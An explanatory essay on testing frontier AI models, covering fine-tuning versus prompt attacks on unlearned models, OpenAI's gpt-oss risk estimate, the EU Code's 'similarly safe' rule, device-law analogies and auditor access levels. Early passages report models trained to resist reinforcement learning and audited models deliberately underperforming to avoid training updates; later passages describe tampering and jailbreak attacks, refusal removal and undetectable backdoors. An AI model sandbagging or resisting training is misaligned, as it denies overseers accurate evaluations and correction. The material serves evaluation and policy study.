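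If nobody can write good demonstrations, testers can use reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to recognise a correct answer. It recovered most of the hidden skill in code but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a weak model that almost never found a correct solution, so there was little to reward. One of the methods made 50 rounds of 640 attempts, or 32,000 in all. If a model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and doesn't improve before its first success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99999^32,000, or about 27%. But a prompt that happens to suggest the right approach might work immediately.

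Reinforcement learning also depends on the model's cooperation, because it can't reward a successful strategy that the model never tries. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports that researchers can train models to resist reinforcement learning in this way. In audits of leading models, such resistance was rare when the prompt gave them little information about their situation, but with more information, some deliberately did badly, and their stated reason was to avoid a training update. Training on good demonstrations avoids this problem because the model learns from someone else's answers. But such demonstrations are hardest to obtain for skills beyond those of human experts, so testers would have to rely on reinforcement learning for those skills.

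### A ceiling can be far too high

For a hosted model that nobody outside the company can fine-tune, the main danger is instead overestimating the risk. The circuit-broken model in the table scored 28% under the best prompt attack and 66% after tampering. If its users can only send prompts, a reviewer who took 66% as the risk would be including 38 points that no tested prompt attack produced. An undiscovered prompt might produce some of those points, but the experiment doesn't show how many.

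A ceiling can be correct almost every time and still be uninformative. If we had assumed that unlearning achieved nothing and set the ceiling for every unlearned model in the table at the original 70%, no prompt attack would have exceeded it. Tampering improves on that assumption only where it gives a clearly lower ceiling, as it does for RMU and TAR. For a hosted model, a low score after a serious attempt at fine-tuning is therefore evidence that prompts won't recover the capability either, but a high score doesn't settle whether they could.

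Ceilings are also unreliable for comparing two versions. The RMU model looks safer than the circuit-broken model after tampering, scoring 57% against 66%, but less safe under the best prompt attack, scoring 34% against 28%. A reviewer who relied on fine-tuning to approve the RMU model as "no worse than" the other could be wrong about how they compare on the prompts that customers and attackers actually send.

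The comparison works better if the new model's upper bound is below a score that testers have already got from the reference model. TAR reached 36% after tampering, while one prompt got 38% from ELM. If 36% is a true upper bound for TAR, no prompt can get more out of it than testers already got out of ELM. This compares only the worst case for each model, so TAR could still score higher than ELM on a particular prompt.

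### OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss

OpenAI used fine-tuning in August 2025 to help decide whether to publish the weights of its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the role of an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing. They used reinforcement learning to stop the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, from refusing requests, then trained it for biology with a web browser, and for cybersecurity on 264 hacking challenges.

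The released model scored 0 on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above the expert level of about 20%. A comparison based on prompts alone would have missed this difference. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

OpenAI mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, another of its models, which it had judged to be below "High", the level at which its safety rules call for stronger protection. Gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. It also scored below o3 on the hacking challenges, and neither model could break into the practice networks without hints. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, gpt-oss was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528. Two other open-weight models,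 Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, came close to gpt-oss on several of OpenAI's biology tests. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field, and OpenAI released it.

For biology, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse as an upper limit on what jailbreaks of o3 could achieve, again using an altered model to infer what prompts could bring out. They were therefore comparing two upper limits. This comparison supports the conclusion that gpt-oss stayed below a level OpenAI had already judged acceptable, but it can't show that gpt-oss offers no more than people could already get from the public o3.

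Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models they compared it with. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the others than it was, which is the more cautious error. Other limitations may have made it look less dangerous than it was. The training sets were small, the scaffolds were simple, and the researchers didn't try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

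METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. Its main remaining objection was that OpenAI had not published the threshold a model must reach to count as High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally in advance, but did not share them. Without them, an outsider can check that gpt-oss scored below o3 but not how close either model came to the threshold. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, but says the approval process did not change its conclusions. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources, or a biology company that retrains the model heavily and publishes the result.

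Wallace and colleagues themselves warn against relying only on comparisons with models that are already public. Each open-weight release might add little to the one before, but a series of them could gradually reach a dangerous level.

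## How the EU Code of Practice and US device law define equivalence

OpenAI decided for itself to judge gpt-oss by comparing it with o3. The European Union has a written rule for such comparisons in the Safety and Security chapter of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Independent experts drafted the Code to help companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Code is voluntary and was published on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The chapter applies only to the few companies that make the most advanced models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only this chapter. Companies that haven't signed must show another way that they comply with the Act.

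The chapter covers systemic risks, which are large-scale harms that the most advanced models could cause. Every signatory must consider at least four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Before releasing a model, the company identifies the risks, tests the model, decides whether the risks are acceptable, and sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Some of these duties don't apply if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one.

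### Which models can serve as the reference

Under Appendix 2.1, a company may use a model as a "safe reference model" for a given risk if all of the following hold:

- The model was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report.
- The company knows enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models, and for other models if the company has everything a full assessment would need, including the weights.
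- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The route for older models requires no assessment under the Code. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models of the time. All three were already on sale, so their developers can use them as references. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. Until then, a company can clear a new model by comparing it with an old one that hasn't yet met the Act's requirements. This mainly helps smaller and cheaper models, since new flagship models usually score higher than those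 of mid-2025.

### The three conditions for "similarly safe or safer"

Appendix 2.2 sets three conditions for the new model, again for one risk at a time:

- **Scenarios:** the company doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could lead to the harm.
- **Benchmarks:** the new model scores no higher than the reference, within a "negligible margin of error", on all relevant "light-weight benchmarks". The company may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
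- **Known differences:** the company knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be reasonably foreseen to raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

The company has to allow a safety margin for uncertainty when it judges the benchmarks and the known differences. It makes the decision itself and justifies it in the Model Report. The AI Office doesn't have to agree before the model goes on sale.

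*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls the clause broad and gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (Anthropic's large, medium and small models) together. If the company can show that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet similar safeguards, it may be able to treat Sonnet as similarly safe. Sonnet's lower scores wouldn't justify this by themselves, because a smaller model is usually cheaper to run. An attacker could therefore afford many more attempts with it, and the chapter lists the ability to run a model at scale as a possible source of risk.

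### What a company gains from the status

| Duty | Ordinary model | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation by independent outsiders before release | Required, unless the company can't find qualified ones | Not required for that risk |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Required | Not required for that risk |
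| New Model Report every six months for a company's most capable models | Required, with some exceptions | Not required if the status covers every identified risk |
| Public summary of the Model Report | Required if needed to assess or reduce risk | Not required |

The company still has to identify the risks, decide whether they are acceptable, and report serious incidents. It's less clear how much of its own testing the company can skip. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, allows "lighter-touch evaluations" of a similarly safe model, but METR warns that the template may not fully adhere to the Code. The chapter's Appendix 2.2 refers to "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, but the only such exemptions the chapter spells out concern outside evaluators, not the company's own tests.

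### The rule as a relation between models

The benchmark condition is a "no worse than" relation. If R is the reference, N the new model and B the set of benchmarks for one risk, it requires:

> score of N on b ≤ score of R on b + tolerance, for every benchmark b in B

Each risk has its own set of benchmarks, so a new version could count as similarly safe on biological weapons risk and still need outside evaluators for cyberattack risk.

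The conditions on scenarios and known differences don't depend on test scores, so they can catch changes that the benchmarks miss. For example, a company that switches from filtering hazardous biology out of the training data to suppressing it after training knows that the new safeguard is easier to undo, even if both models score the same on a quiz. But a company that investigates less will know of fewer differences, which weakens the condition on known differences. The requirement to consider what is reasonably foreseeable limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

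The chapter's glossary treats copies of a model with different tools, fine-tuning or safeguards as different versions, and comparisons under Appendix 2 are between single versions. If a company adds a web browser to a model it has already cleared, it creates a new version that needs its own comparison. Similarly, programmers in the PCF example had to recheck equivalences after adding parallel or.

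Customers can also connect a model to their own tools, which the chapter covers through its testing rules. Appendix 3.2 requires tests to match the model's expected use, for example with equivalent scaffolds or tools. Expected use includes products the company is planning or considering, and known uses of similar models unless the company can rule them out for its own. Measure 7.6 requires a new assessment if people's use of the model later changes materially and this undermines the case that its risks are acceptable.

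The glossary doesn't specify which versions to compare when each model exists with and without safeguards. The released gpt-oss refused to answer questions about biological threats, so it would pass a benchmark of such questions against any reference model. Under Appendix 3.4, testers are to have the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, and staff are to look for refusals that make a model seem less capable than it is. Comparing two versions without safeguards fits these rules best, but Appendix 2.2 doesn't explicitly require it.

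### How much elicitation a light-weight benchmark needs

The glossary doesn't define "light-weight". Appendix 2.2 requires companies to run the benchmarks according to Measure 3.2, which refers to Appendix 3. That appendix requires state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what the relevant misuse actors could do, and its examples include scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning. But Measure 1.2 provides for "lighter-touch" evaluations during development that don't have to follow Appendix 3. A company might argue that a light-weight benchmark is one of these evaluations.

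The choice can reverse the result. Suppose the reference is the TAR model from Che and colleagues' experiments and the new model is the circuit-broken one. Their scores on questions about hazardous biology were:

| Elicitation | Reference (TAR) | New model (circuit breaking) | New model no higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 28% | 26% | Yes |
| Best prompt attack | 29% | 28% | Yes |
| Best tampering attack | 36% | 66% | No |

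The last row matters most if the weights are public, because anyone can then fine-tune the models.

The stricter reading fits the wording better, because the exemption in Measure 1.2 is for routine checks at chosen points in a model's life, whereas Appendix 2.2 refers directly to Measure 3.2. On this reading, "light-weight" describes the test, such as a short set of questions a computer can mark, and the company still has to elicit each model's full ability.

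The main argument for the looser reading is practical. Appendix 3.4 suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so a company that had to do full elicitation for every comparison would save little of its own time, though it would still save the time and cost of working with outside evaluators.

### The margin of error

The benchmark condition can't work without some tolerance. Suppose the new model is an exact copy of the reference, and chance alone decides which scores higher on each of ten independent benchmarks. Ignoring ties, the copy has a 1 in 1,024 chance of scoring no higher than the reference on any of the ten. With a tolerance of two standard errors of the score difference on each benchmark, its chance of passing rises to about 79%.

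That tolerance may be far from negligible. If both models answer about 60% of a 200-question benchmark correctly and make independent mistakes, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 4.9 percentage points. A tolerance of two standard errors is almost 10 points, and a new model that is truly 5 points better would pass about 84% of the time. Reducing the tolerance to 2 points would take about 4,800 questions.

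The required safety margin seems to work in the opposite direction. If it means the new model must score at least two standard errors below the reference, an exact copy would pass a single benchmark only about 2% of the time. The chapter gives no figure for either margin and doesn't explain how they fit together. A company could therefore choose margins that most of its updates would meet, although it would have to justify them to the AI Office.

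### Substantial equivalence of medical devices

The United States has cleared medical devices by comparison since 1976. For most devices of moderate risk, a manufacturer doesn't have to prove safety and effectiveness from scratch. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, it notifies the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. Section 513(i) defines the term. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate and meet one of two further conditions:

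- It has the same technological characteristics.
- It has different characteristics that don't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the data show that it is as safe and effective as a legally marketed device.

For example, a manufacturer might change the plastic in a catheter. The intended use is the same, and the old catheter's material could also have irritated tissue, so laboratory tests may be enough. If the new catheter also released a drug, the FDA would have to ask about doses and side effects, which did not apply to the old catheter.

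Under US device law, the intended use largely determines the class of contexts. The FDA compares devices mainly for the uses that the manufacturer proposes, although doctors may use them in other ways. A general-purpose model has no short list of intended uses, so the Code relies on scenarios of harm. A manufacturer also has to wait for the FDA's clearance before selling a device, whereas a company using the Code judges its own model.

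Equivalence to a predicate is evidence that a device is safe only to the extent that the predicate is known to be safe. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court agreed with a lower court that the 510(k) process is "focused on equivalence, not safety". The Court noted that the law had let devices from before 1976 stay on the market without FDA review, and that manufacturers could sell new devices by showing that they were equivalent to these older ones.

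### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

A device that the FDA has cleared under 510(k) can serve as the predicate for the next one, so a chain of predicates can be any length. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the ancestry of the ASR XL, an artificial hip made by DePuy in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. The hip's predicates, and their predicates in turn, span 95 devices and more than five decades. They include metal-on-metal hips from before 1976 that had since gone out of use.

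The FDA cleared the ASR XL without requiring a clinical trial. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in August 2010, after surgeons worldwide had implanted about 93,000. In a UK registry, about 13% of patients with an ASR XL needed another operation within five years.

One failure is enough to show that a device can pass a comparison with its predicates without anyone testing whether the design works well in patients. It doesn't show that chains usually lead to bad devices, and a long chain can also consist of real improvements. US law bars a device from serving as a predicate if the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found it misbranded or adulterated, but not if the manufacturer simply stopped selling it.

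In November 2018, the FDA said that nearly 20% of 510(k) clearances at the time relied on a predicate more than ten years old.

### Whether the Code allows chains

Suppose model A has completed the full assessment, including tests by outsiders. The company releases B as similarly safe to A, without outside tests, and then wants to release C by comparing it with B. Approximate equivalence isn't transitive, so small increases in risk can add up along such a chain. The Code allows the comparison with B only if B has "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process", as Appendix 2.1 requires of any reference model released after the Code.

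The last paragraph of Appendix 2.2 suggests that B hasn't completed the full assessment. If A stops being a valid reference, the company has six months to find another reference for B or complete the parts of the full assessment that B skipped. If B had already completed the full assessment, nothing would be left to complete. On this reading, C has to be compared with A or another fully assessed model, so chains are impossible.

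Measure 1.2 supports the opposite reading, because it requires every model to go through the full assessment before release and makes no exception for similarly safe ones. Appendix 3.5 requires outside evaluators "unless" the model is similarly safe, so B may have completed everything the process required of it even without them. On this reading, B can be a reference for C, and C for a fourth model.

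The wording doesn't settle the question. The preamble says the chapter should be interpreted in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, which favours the reading that blocks chains. A company that wanted to build one could still reasonably argue from Measure 1.2 that this is allowed.

Even if the Code allows chains, they are more fragile than those under 510(k). Under the Code, a model loses its status as a reference if there are reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable, and the company then has six months to deal with any model that relied on it. Under 510(k), recalling a device doesn't automatically cancel the clearance of devices that used it as a predicate.

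Blocking chains would also leave a gap at the first comparison. If A predates the Code, B can qualify as similarly safe to A even though no outsider has evaluated either model under the Code for that risk. The first devices cleared by comparison with a product from before 1976 were in the same position.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, but on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

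Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked about safety and security, including independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, the duties that similarly safe status reduces. The other went to more than 30 companies and asked about copyright and summaries of training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead reports that the replies from more than 30 companies were about safety and security, so it is unclear how many companies had to explain their evaluations. It also says that a request doesn't mean the Commission has found a violation.

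OpenAI and Anthropic were among those the EU AI Office wrote to. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that it did so after their models broke into outside organisations during the summer, because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents.

None of these accounts mentions a company that relied on similarly safe status, or a decision by the AI Office on whether one could. Such cases are hard for outsiders to find under the rules, because the company's justification goes to the AI Office in the Model Report and the status removes the duty to publish a summary. The requests could still bring some cases to the AI Office's attention, since a company that used no outside evaluators would have to explain why. If the information it receives is inadequate, the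 AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model.

The AI Office could also clarify terms such as "light-weight". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Office may issue guidance on the Code's concepts and will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027.

### California's "substantially modified" models

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model of this kind or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators.

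The Act doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they decide when a change is big enough to need a new report. A developer therefore sets its own threshold, but the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a large developer doesn't follow its framework. Smaller developers also have to publish reports, but not a framework, so they don't have to explain how they decide when a new report is needed.

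The California test depends on the size of a change, not its direction. A version that refuses dangerous requests far more often could count as substantially modified, even though it would easily pass a "no worse than" comparison. The Act doesn't require a particular benchmark or reference model.

The Code also does not specify which earlier version of a model an update should be compared with. If a developer compares each update only with the one before, small changes can add up without requiring a new report. FDA guidance from 2017 addresses the same problem in medical devices by advising manufacturers to compare a changed device with the version in their most recent 510(k) clearance, so that they assess the small changes made since then together.

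## Ranking the tests from fixed prompts to fine-tuning access

The EU Code leaves companies room to argue about how hard they must test a model before calling it similarly safe. Such arguments would be easier to settle if we could rank tests by strength. One way to do this is to ask which tests can imitate which others:

Class D is at least as strong as class C if, for every test in C, some test in D produces the same observation using a bounded amount of extra resources.

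A tester who sees a model's replies can score them, and so can imitate a tester who sees only the score. The first tester can therefore tell apart any two models that the second can. The imitation needs a time limit because a tester with unlimited time could imitate a very clever test by trying every prompt.

> Class D is strictly stronger than class C if it is at least as strong and also separates some pair of models that C does not.

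To show that one class of tests is strictly stronger than another, we need a pair of models that the stronger class can distinguish and the weaker class cannot. Two classes may also be incomparable, which means that neither can simulate the other.

### Four levels of access to a predictor

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) ranks tests by their access to a program that predicts yes-or-no events. In its example, a medical board audits a program that estimates each patient's chance of surviving for five years. The board receives a patient's file and an outcome, which is either what really happened or a random draw with the program's estimate as the probability of survival. The board then guesses which it received. The program passes if no test in a stated family has a distinguishing advantage above ε.

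| Access | What the board sees besides the file and outcome | How it imitates the level above |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | |
| Samples | The program's estimate for this patient | It ignores the estimate |
| Queries | The program's estimate for any patient it asks about | It asks about this patient |
| Code | The program's full description | It runs the program |

A board with the code can imitate queries only if it has enough computing power to run the program, so Dwork and colleagues let the size of the tests grow with the length of the code.

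Seeing the estimates can increase the board's advantage. Suppose every patient really has a 50% chance of survival, but the program gives half of them 80% and the rest 20%, using a rule too complicated for the board to work out from the files. Without the estimates, the board sees half the patients survive in either case, so its advantage is 0. With them, it can check whether the outcome was the more likely one according to the estimate. This happens 80% of the time if the program generated the outcomes and 50% of the time if nature did, so the advantage is 0.3.

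Dwork and colleagues also show that queries are strictly stronger than samples, but only if the board can choose its queries after seeing the case. If the board makes all its queries beforehand and keeps t bits of notes, there are 2^t possible sets of notes, and each can be built into a test that needs only sample access. One of these tests makes the same guesses as the board, so the queries add no power.

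The proof that later queries help uses a program that must solve harder problems for each successive group of patients. To check the program's answer to a hard problem, the board asks it to solve several easier ones and combines the results. This lets the board catch mistakes on problems it couldn't solve alone.

A program may have to be much larger to pass the stronger tests. Dwork and colleagues construct a program that starts with an estimate of 50% for everyone and corrects its estimates whenever a test has an advantage above ε. The mean squared difference between the estimates and the true probabilities is at most 1/4 at the start, and each correction reduces it by at least 3ε²/4, so with ε = 0.1 the process ends after at most 33 corrections.

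With sample access, each correction adds little more than a copy of the successful test, so the program's size grows in proportion to s/ε², where s is the size of the tests. With query access, each correction also needs a copy of the current program for each of the test's q queries. This multiplies the size by roughly q each time, which gives a bound of s times q to a power proportional to 1/ε². With code access, the exponent can grow exponentially in 1/ε².

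Some growth of this kind seems unavoidable. Dwork and colleagues show that if counting groups of k mutually linked points in a network is as hard as researchers believe, then no fixed polynomial in the size of the tests and 1/ε is always enough to pass tests with queries. They see this as an argument for giving auditors of risk-prediction programs at least query access. Their upper bound for code access is higher, but that doesn't prove reading the code reveals more than querying it.

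In these theorems, the board knows which program it is auditing and tries to tell the predictor's outcomes from nature's. A tester of language models instead tries to tell which model is answering. Srivastava matches passive, adaptive and white-box testers of AI models to the sample, query and code levels. The comparison is useful, but the theorems don't automatically apply to these testers.

### Eight classes of tests for language models

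In the ranking below, each class keeps everything that the classes above it allow.

| Tests | What they add | Pair that shows the step is real | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts, scored for correctness | Starting point | | One reply per prompt |
| Fixed prompts, full output distributions | The replies and how often each occurs | Two copies of ResNet-50 with almost the same accuracy but different labels on about 16% of photographs | Under $1 per audit |
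| Token probabilities | The probability of each possible next token | **No pair** if replies are unlimited; on a budget, a model before and after one training step | $0.14 a year for hourly checks |
| Adaptive prompts | Prompts outside the list, chosen after seeing earlier replies | Two eye-disease classifiers that differed clearly only on a new camera; **no measured pair** for adaptivity itself | $2.20 a year for hourly checks with border inputs |
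| Optimised adversarial prompts | A systematic search for prompts that defeat safeguards | Llama models treated with ELM and gradient difference: 24% and 25% on plain biology questions, 38% and 27% under the best prompt attack | No figure in the cases |
| Scaffolds and tools | Repeated calls, memory, actions and their results | GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5: both 97.5% on single answers, but 7.8% and 30.2% in games | $17,000 to $50,000 per run for GPT-6 Astra |
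| Fine-tuning service | Further training on chosen data | Lee and colleagues' matched model and oracle: nearly the same predictions, but the matched model relearned Korean much faster | 500 steps on 8 million tokens |
| Full weights | Internal states, gradients and direct edits | **No pair** | Computing, plus the risk of a leak |

Access to token probabilities mainly saves money, because a tester without it can estimate the same probabilities by sampling enough replies. Sampling doesn't work if the service always returns the most likely token, because the text is then the same whether that token had a probability of 60% or 90%.

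Tests that use adaptive prompts, adversarial prompts or scaffolds all rely on a model's replies to text, so none of them can distinguish two models that answer every possible prompt alike. They differ in how well they find prompts that the models answer differently, so their ranking depends on the testing budget.

Two of the pairs are imperfect evidence for their steps. Che and colleagues compared adversarial prompts with plain questions, not with a person adapting prompts by hand. The games that separated GPT-5.6 from Opus 5 also involved different tasks from the single-answer puzzles, so part of the gap may come from the tasks.

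Fine-tuning is a strictly stronger test than prompting, even with unlimited prompts, because one training step distinguishes the two-parameter models A and B, which no prompt can do. Lee and colleagues' pair of trained language models is a similar case, although the two models' predictions were only nearly equal.

A tester with the weights can run any training job that a fine-tuning service offers, so access to the weights is at least as strong a test as access to the service. To show that it is strictly stronger, we would need two models that behave alike after every job the service offers but differently after a direct change to their internals. Nobody appears to have published such a pair. The nearest evidence comes from Lee and colleagues' tests, where one unlearning method was weak against only one way of fine-tuning, which a service might not offer.

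Comparing the two files of weights number by number wouldn't help, because it would flag a harmless change, such as storing the same model in a different numerical format, as readily as a dangerous one.

### Where the ranking branches

The table assumes that testers keep all their earlier access as they move down, but real services don't always work this way. Most accept any prompt but, as Chauvin and colleagues found, don't return token probabilities. It is hard to rank a tester who has this kind of access against one who gets probabilities for a fixed list of prompts. Free choice of prompts lets a tester ask about things the list leaves out, while probabilities reveal small changes with fewer queries.

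Scaffolds and fine-tuning also become incomparable on a limited budget. In principle, a tester with a fine-tuning service can reproduce any scaffolded test by training for zero steps and then running the scaffold. But money spent on training can't be spent on long runs. If one tester spends $1,000 on scaffolded runs, and another spends $1,000 on training and then asks each model plain questions, each may find differences that the other misses.

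The second tester can distinguish the two-parameter models A and B, which no scaffold can do. The first tester can distinguish two models that write equally good first drafts of a script but differ in whether they can fix the script when it fails. The second tester misses this difference if training improves both models' first drafts equally, because plain questions never give either model an error message.

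The closest real example is a pair of models from O'Brien and colleagues. The filtered model looked safer after fine-tuning, while the circuit-broken model looked safer when the prompt supplied the answer. Both tests distinguish the models but rank them in opposite orders, so which model counts as "no worse than" the other depends on the test. Nobody appears to have run scaffolds and fine-tuning on the same set of model pairs with equal resources, so we don't know how often the rankings reverse.

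### Holding the weights and being able to read them

A tester with the weights can calculate every number a model produces internally, but those numbers don't come with an explanation. Dwork and colleagues' results show that full access may not be enough, because a predictor can pass every efficient test that reads its code and still give probabilities far from the true ones. The tester has all the information but lacks the computing power to find the error. Efficient testers who have the whole network also can't detect some of the backdoors that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues describe.

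One way to read a model is to use a probe, a small tool that tries to recognise a condition from the model's internal state. Srivastava calculates how many samples are enough to estimate a model's risk in use with a probe:

> (18 / (γ²r²)) × ln(12/η)

Here r is the permitted error, η is the permitted chance of exceeding it, and γ is the probe's quality, which is 1 for a perfect probe and close to 0 for one that guesses. With r and η both at 0.05, a perfect probe needs about 39,500 samples. A probe that is right 60% of the time, whether or not the condition is present, has γ = 0.2 and needs almost a million samples.

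Srivastava's white-box tester may also have a sample of real requests, which the other testers don't. Anyone who has such a sample and can judge the replies could run the model on it and average the losses. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the error of an average, about 740 requests would give the same accuracy, so in this calculation the real requests help much more than the weights do.

### The case against query-only audits

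*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known argument for giving auditors deeper access. Black-box access lets an auditor only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities, and white-box access adds the weights, the gradients and the ability to fine-tune. Casper and colleagues use "outside-the-box" for information about how the developer built and tested the system, such as training data, source code and internal test results.

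They give several reasons why queries alone are not enough. Auditors can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, and a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors also can't examine the model separately from the filters around it. With gradients, auditors can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to cause a failure, and the resulting prompts are often nonsense strings that a person would never think to try.

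Casper and colleagues also argue that internal access can provide evidence that a fault is absent. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a model changes its answers to suit a user's politics. Queries can only produce examples in which it does or doesn't. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal state whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, the auditor would have better evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers to the user's politics. They acknowledge that such methods are imperfect, and a classifier may fail to find the information only because it is too weak.

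Query access is sometimes enough for a strong attack. Casper and colleagues themselves describe some black-box attacks on language models as competitive, and they report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from optimising a prompt on an open model and then sending it to the closed one. An auditor without the weights can therefore get some of the power of white-box methods, although a prompt optimised for one model may not work on another. Che and colleagues' later results are more direct evidence for deeper access, because tampering recovered far more from most of their unlearned models than prompts did.

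*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. It points out that queries work on any kind of model, show how the system behaves, and avoid some of the risks of stronger access.

### Security and confidentiality

A company might withhold access mainly because someone could steal the model or its design, or misuse what the auditors learn. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) review these risks in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Even token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture. Auditors who fine-tune a model may discover ways around its safeguards, and a leak of those methods would help an attacker. An auditor who works for several companies could also accidentally carry one company's methods to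 another. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time.

Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can use the weights without taking them away. A company can offer an interface through which auditors run their own procedures on its servers. In their list of techniques, this "de facto" white-box access allows everything that full white-box access does except copying the model. Auditors could also develop tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one, or work in a secure room at the company. Casper and colleagues compare such arrangements with nuclear inspections and financial audits, and suggest that employees may be a greater risk than auditors because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

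These answers address theft better than misuse. An auditor who finds a reliable way around a safeguard can remember it without copying any weights, so the company still depends on confidentiality agreements. Casper and colleagues also admit that designing a secure and flexible interface is an open problem. Some combinations of internal numbers may let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so a company would have to examine each type of request.

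Papers label access inconsistently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access and reserve white-box for auditors who can also change the training objective. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box access, along with documents and source code. Readers therefore can't tell from a report of "grey-box access" whether the auditor could fine-tune the model.

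### What evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, outside evaluators mostly had query access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, and little time. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, compared with the EU Code's 20 business days. A week is enough time to run existing tests, but seldom enough to design new ones or repeat those that fail.

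Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. They suggest that query access with minimal information might suit a minor update or a low-risk model, and that evaluators should get grey-box access when capabilities jump significantly. White-box access would suit step changes in capability, or cases where the decision to release depends on the results. But a company has to decide whether an update is minor before the evaluators start. If it wrongly judges an update to be minor, and the update affects only how the model responds to fine-tuning, query access won't reveal the mistake.

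At least a few organisations gained much deeper access in late 2026. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October, Anthropic announced it had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. Their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* adds that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Excluding the architecture could limit study of the model's internals.

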